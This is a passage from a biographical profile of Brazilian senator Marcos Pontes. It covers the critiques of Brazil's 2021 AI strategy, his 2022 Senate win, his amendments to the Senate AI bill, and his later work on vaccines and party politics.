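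This last remark is unfair, because the passages on automated decisions are quite careful. But Magrani had support on the missing budget and responsibilities. Fabro Steibel, who heads the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, told Nunes (2021), in *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante*, that the document was too generic to guide spending. Germany, by comparison, had promised €3 billion with its strategy in 2018. Fabio Rua of IBM defended the ministry in the same article. He agreed that the strategy was late and could have been better organised, but thought it contained what it needed to and was a start. He also said, wrongly, that no other country in Latin America had one. Magrani had already mentioned Colombia's, and the audit court lists a Mexican one from 2018.

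The audit court agreed with the critics. Few of the strategy's 73 actions had a numerical target or a deadline. The ministry had not recorded where Brazil stood at the start or chosen indicators, so nobody would be able to tell whether the strategy had worked. To show what was missing, the auditors rewrote the action "institute technology training programmes for teachers and educators" so that the ministry would set up three online programmes, in statistics, data science and AI, for at least 2,000 teachers by 2023. They found a firm target in a different government plan, which was to use AI in at least 12 federal services by 2022. The rules for this kind of survey did not allow the auditors to make recommendations, but the court ordered a later check on how the ministry was carrying out the strategy, according to TCU's *Utilização de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Federal*.

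The ministry replied that it would set up the governance and monitoring through internal rules. The ordinance that created the strategy did give it that duty. The ministry kept part of its promise, as MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento das Atividades* (2022), which covers events up to December 2021, describes a governance committee already at work. But the report still discusses possible methods for devising indicators, which the ministry should have settled before the launch.

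The government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva began revising the 2021 strategy in December 2023 and presented a Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan in July 2024. The plan builds on it and adds funding of about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028. More than half of this is credit, according to MCTI's 2025 presentation *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*. The part from the ordinary federal budget needs confirming every year. Another R$5.6 billion comes as grants from the FNDCT, the fund that Congress had protected in 2021.

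Pontes has since assessed the strategy himself, as rapporteur for Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation of national AI policy for the Senate's science committee. It concludes that the strategy and the newer plan still lack quantified targets, structured indicators and a formal division of responsibilities. Magrani and the auditors had found largely the same faults in 2021, when Pontes was the minister in charge. The evaluation's main example of practical success is a network of ten applied AI research centres, which the ministry set up with FAPESP and the committee that manages the Brazilian internet. The centres are a solid result of his time in office, but the programme dates from 2020, before the strategy existed.

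Pontes left the ministry on 31 March 2022 because Brazilian law requires ministers who want to run for office to step down six months before the election. He was succeeded by Paulo Alvim, the ministry's secretary for entrepreneurship and innovation, whose department had produced the AI strategy.

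## What has he done as a senator since his election in 2022?

On 2 October 2022 Pontes won São Paulo's seat in the Senate with 10,714,913 votes, or 49.68% of the total. Brazil elects senators in a single round, so he did not need a majority.

### The 2022 election

Pontes had belonged to the PSL since 2018. In February 2022 it merged with another party to form União Brasil, and he soon left for the Liberal Party, which Bolsonaro had joined a few months before. Bolsonaro's allies had expected to run the television presenter José Luiz Datena for the Senate, but he dropped out at the end of June. Pontes then became the Senate candidate on the ticket of Tarcísio de Freitas, another of Bolsonaro's former ministers, who ran successfully for governor of São Paulo.

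His main opponent was Márcio França, a former governor whose candidacy Lula supported. França belonged to the Brazilian Socialist Party, for which Pontes had stood in 2014. Polls showed França ahead until the end, but he lost with about 36% of the vote.

Pontes probably owed the result more to Bolsonaro than to his own fame. Bolsonaro took 47.7% of São Paulo's presidential vote on the same day, close to Pontes's share. The law professor Janaina Paschoal, who had won more than two million votes for the state assembly in 2018, also sought right-wing votes. She ran without Bolsonaro's backing and got about 2%.

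Brazilian senators serve eight years. Each state has three, electing one at one general election and two at the next. In 2026 São Paulo voted on the two seats it had last filled in 2018, including the one for which Pontes had been second alternate. His own term runs until the end of January 2031.

### The artificial intelligence bill

A commission of legal experts wrote the first draft of the AI bill (2338/2023), which the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced in 2023. That August, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it and several related bills. The committee elected Pontes vice-chair on 17 August, according to Senado Federal. Eduardo Gomes, a senator from Pontes's party, became rapporteur, the member who writes the text the committee votes on.

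The version the Senate eventually passed bans systems of "excessive" risk. Vilela, a columnist for the newspaper Brasília Capital, gives as examples weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes. High-risk systems are legal, but whoever builds or uses them has extra duties, such as assessing their likely effects and checking for discriminatory bias. People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, contest a decision and have a person review it. Lighter rules apply to other systems.

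Several regulators would share the supervision in a network called the SIA. The data protection authority would coordinate it, and existing regulators, such as the central bank, would supervise their own sectors. Before the vote, Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, reported that Gomes preferred this to a single new agency because he wanted less bureaucracy.

Pontes proposed a complete replacement for the bill in November 2023, before Gomes had written a report. The law firm Campos Thomaz summarised the changes in *Amendment* (2023). Pontes added new principles, removed the bill's rights for people affected by AI, and proposed assessing risk by a method based on probability. Gomes kept both the rights and the list of high-risk uses.

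Removing the rights was the most serious of these changes. His ministry had relied on the data protection law in 2021, but that law covers only decisions made entirely by machine, so it does little to help someone when a bank clerk or doctor turns them away on an AI system's recommendation.

His argument against the list of high-risk uses was better. In a mid-2024 interview with Congresso em Foco, he complained that the original bill treated everything in the health sector as high-risk. He said companies would then stop developing medical AI in Brazil, even a system that only looked at mammograms to help a doctor decide. He was exaggerating, since high-risk systems would still be legal. But he had read the original bill correctly, and the Senate's final version is narrower. It counts health systems as high-risk only when they help with diagnosis or treatment and pose a relevant risk to people's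 physical or mental integrity.

In the same interview he gave Gomes's draft 60 out of 100, where zero was the original bill and 100 the text he wanted. He was in no hurry to get the remaining changes. He thought Brazil should wait to see how other countries' laws turned out, and that ideally the United Nations would set general guidelines first. He compared Brazil to someone driving at night on the BR-101, a winding and foggy coastal highway, where a sensible driver stays 50 to 100 metres behind a lorry whose driver knows the road and watches its lights.

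This advice still looks fairly sound, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI law. He also said that waiting would not endanger anyone because big companies "already have compliance", meaning departments that check whether they follow the rules. That argument is weaker, because those departments mostly enforce existing laws and smaller companies may not have one.

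Pontes mainly argued that Brazil had more to lose from too little AI than from too much. "It is riskier not to use artificial intelligence than to use it," he told Congresso em Foco. He said that staying out would hurt research and the economy and leave Brazilians less able to protect themselves, since "you can only mitigate the risk of something you know". In a 2024 article for the same site, he wrote that fear must not paralyse the country, though he also wanted the law to protect people. He believed it was possible to regulate only the applications of AI, not the technology itself.

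That last point is hard to reconcile with his objection to Gomes's draft, which regulated applications. Perhaps he meant that regulators should judge each system separately instead of listing whole sectors. He also wrote that the European Union and the United Kingdom had created regulations and then had to revise them, but the United Kingdom had no general AI law at the time.

Pontes was also vice-president of a parliamentary group for competitiveness, which had hosted a dinner where Gomes, members of the government and business representatives discussed the bill. On 1 July 2024 he chaired the committee's hearing on how to classify risk, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Six of the seven speakers came from companies or business associations. Rights groups and a trade union federation spoke the next day, so the hearings as a whole were more balanced.

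He submitted 15 amendments, counting the replacement text. The Senate's record of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that Gomes accepted one in full and six in part, and rejected eight. Gomes explained some of his choices in the minutes of the committee's last meeting on the bill, *Ata da 24ª Reunião* (2024). Two of Pontes's amendments helped to change the article on affected people's rights and the exceptions to the law. Three more helped to remove what Gomes called excessive requirements for impact assessments. Other senators had asked for similar changes, so it is difficult to say how much Pontes achieved alone. But the text did move in his direction, for instance by making a preliminary assessment of a system's risk good practice instead of compulsory.

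Pontes missed that meeting, on 5 December 2024, when the committee approved the bill. The minutes record a formal request for his absence but no reason. Five days later the full Senate passed the bill by a show of hands. Pontes was not among the four senators who had their opposition recorded, but that does not show he supported the bill, because a show of hands leaves no record of individual votes in favour. He proposed none of the 45 amendments that senators submitted after the committee finished its text. He seems to have accepted the compromise, or at least not to have thought it worth opposing.

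Supporters of stricter rules were already answering arguments like his before he put them into an amendment. In August 2023 the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued in its *Nota Técnica* (2023) that regulation opens a path to responsible use and can itself promote innovation. Two days before the committee vote, the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil backed Gomes's text in *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It regretted the weaker protection for workers but was more worried about pressure from powerful industries. That November the left-wing news site Brasil de Fato had reported objections to widening the exceptions and to fixing the list of high-risk uses in the law.

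Gomes gave the best answer about the list, which he kept open so that regulators could add to it. He pointed out that a closed list would be unfair to business, because a company with a dangerous but unlisted use would escape the duties its competitors had to meet. Pontes's approach, which did not depend on a list, might also have avoided this problem, but companies would have found it harder to know in advance which rules applied to them.

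Gomes also made concessions to the right that were unrelated to innovation. He removed passages on disinformation and the integrity of information to get the bill through without a recorded vote, according to Brasil de Fato. Other senators had proposed those cuts.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chamber postponed its vote until after the elections. On 1 October deputies were still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate will have to consider it again, and Pontes will have another chance to state his position.

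### Laws, vaccines and disasters

Pontes's bill to honour Ayrton Senna, a three-time Formula One champion who died in a crash in 1994, became law in mid-2026. The law enters Senna's name in the Book of Heroes and Heroines of the Fatherland, an official register of people whom Congress considers national heroes. In Senado Notícias' *Marcos Pontes celebra inclusão de Ayrton Senna no Livro dos Heróis* (2026), Pontes praised Senna as an example of patriotism and determination.

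In their video call in 2006, Lula told Pontes that he reminded him of Senna with the Brazilian flag. Relations between the two have since cooled. In the 8 July speech in which he celebrated the law, Pontes attacked Lula for raising his middle finger at an official ceremony and called the gesture a degradation of the presidency.

Pontes has barely started his work on vaccines, but it could matter more than the Senna law, which is purely symbolic. On 2 September 2026, a new subcommittee of the Senate's science committee elected him chair, according to Senado Notícias' *Pontes vai presidir Subcomissão sobre Desenvolvimento de Vacinas* (2026). The subcommittee was created to follow scientific progress on vaccines. Pontes said Brazil should always value vaccination, not only in a pandemic, and he wants structural changes in how the country handles dangerous germs.

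He used the occasion to defend Orion, a laboratory under construction in Campinas, in São Paulo state. It will be the first in Brazil with the highest level of biological containment, needed for the most dangerous viruses, and its researchers will also have access to a particle accelerator. Pontes put the cost at around R$2 billion. He conceded that it was expensive, but asked, "how much does a person's life cost?" He expected the laboratory to be ready in 2027.

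Nearly three months later, on 25 November, the senators approved his request for a public hearing on Brazil's progress with the vaccines it needs and what its priorities should be. *Audiência pública debaterá produção de vacinas* (Senado Notícias, 2026) gives a sensible guest list, which includes the health and science ministries, the medicines regulator and the country's main public vaccine makers, the Butantan Institute and Fiocruz's Bio-Manguinhos. The subcommittee had not set a date for the hearing.

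Pontes also writes a column for the technology pages of the news portal iG. On 12 November he used it to support a bill (5002/2023) for a national policy on disaster risk. The Senate's constitution and justice committee had approved the bill. In *Não controlamos a natureza, mas podemos nos antecipar a ela*, Pontes (2026) argued that governments should plan what to do before, during and after a disaster instead of only reacting to it.

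### His standing in the party

In February 2025 Pontes ran for president of the Senate against his party's wishes. The Liberal Party had agreed to support Davi Alcolumbre, a centrist who had held the post from 2019 to 2021, and expected a place in the Senate's leadership in return. Many of Bolsonaro's voters disliked the deal because Alcolumbre had not acted on requests to impeach Supreme Court judges. But Bolsonaro wanted the deal, and he publicly criticised Pontes's candidacy and reminded him that he owed his election to Bolsonaro.

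Alcolumbre won with 73 of the 81 votes. Pontes got four, as did Eduardo Girão of the small party Novo. The ballot was secret, but the Liberal Party had more than a dozen senators, so most of them must have voted against their colleague. The party got the first vice-presidency of the Senate, which went to Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur of the AI bill.

The party does not seem to have held this against Pontes for long. In July 2026, when it chose Bolsonaro's eldest son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, as its presidential candidate, Pontes's name came up as a possible running mate. He met the party's president, Valdemar Costa Neto, the day before the convention. Costa Neto would not confirm whether they had discussed the vice-presidency, but said that Pontes's name was "excellent for everything". Pontes wrote on X on 26 July that it was an honour to be considered and that he felt "even more prepared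 for greater challenges" (Maffi, 2026, *Astronauta Marcos Pontes diz ser uma honra ter nome cotado para vice*). He had more than four years of his term left, so he could have run and kept his seat if he lost.

Flávio Bolsonaro chose Alfredo Gaspar, a federal deputy from Alagoas, as his running mate on 5 August. *Após impasse, Flávio anuncia Alfredo Gaspar como vice* (Verenicz, 2026) reports that the party had wanted a partner who would widen its coalition, and settled for a ticket from its own ranks only after allied parties refused. Pontes's party was therefore not the reason he was passed over. A candidate from Alagoas, in the Northeast, Lula's strongest region, may have been more useful than an astronaut from São Paulo, where the right was already strong.

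Lula won the election in October. His new term and Pontes's both end in January 2031, so Pontes will probably spend the rest of his time in the Senate in opposition. Lula plans to strengthen the science ministry, has announced that he wants to create a Brazilian AI and would like João Campos, a politician from Pernambuco, to be the minister, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2026). In November the Liberal Party again passed over Pontes, choosing Rogério Marinho as its candidate for the next Senate presidency. Vidotti's *PL lança candidatura de Rogério Marinho à presidência do Senado* (2026) reported that Marinho was seeking a deal with another senator, Tereza Cristina, to unite the opposition.
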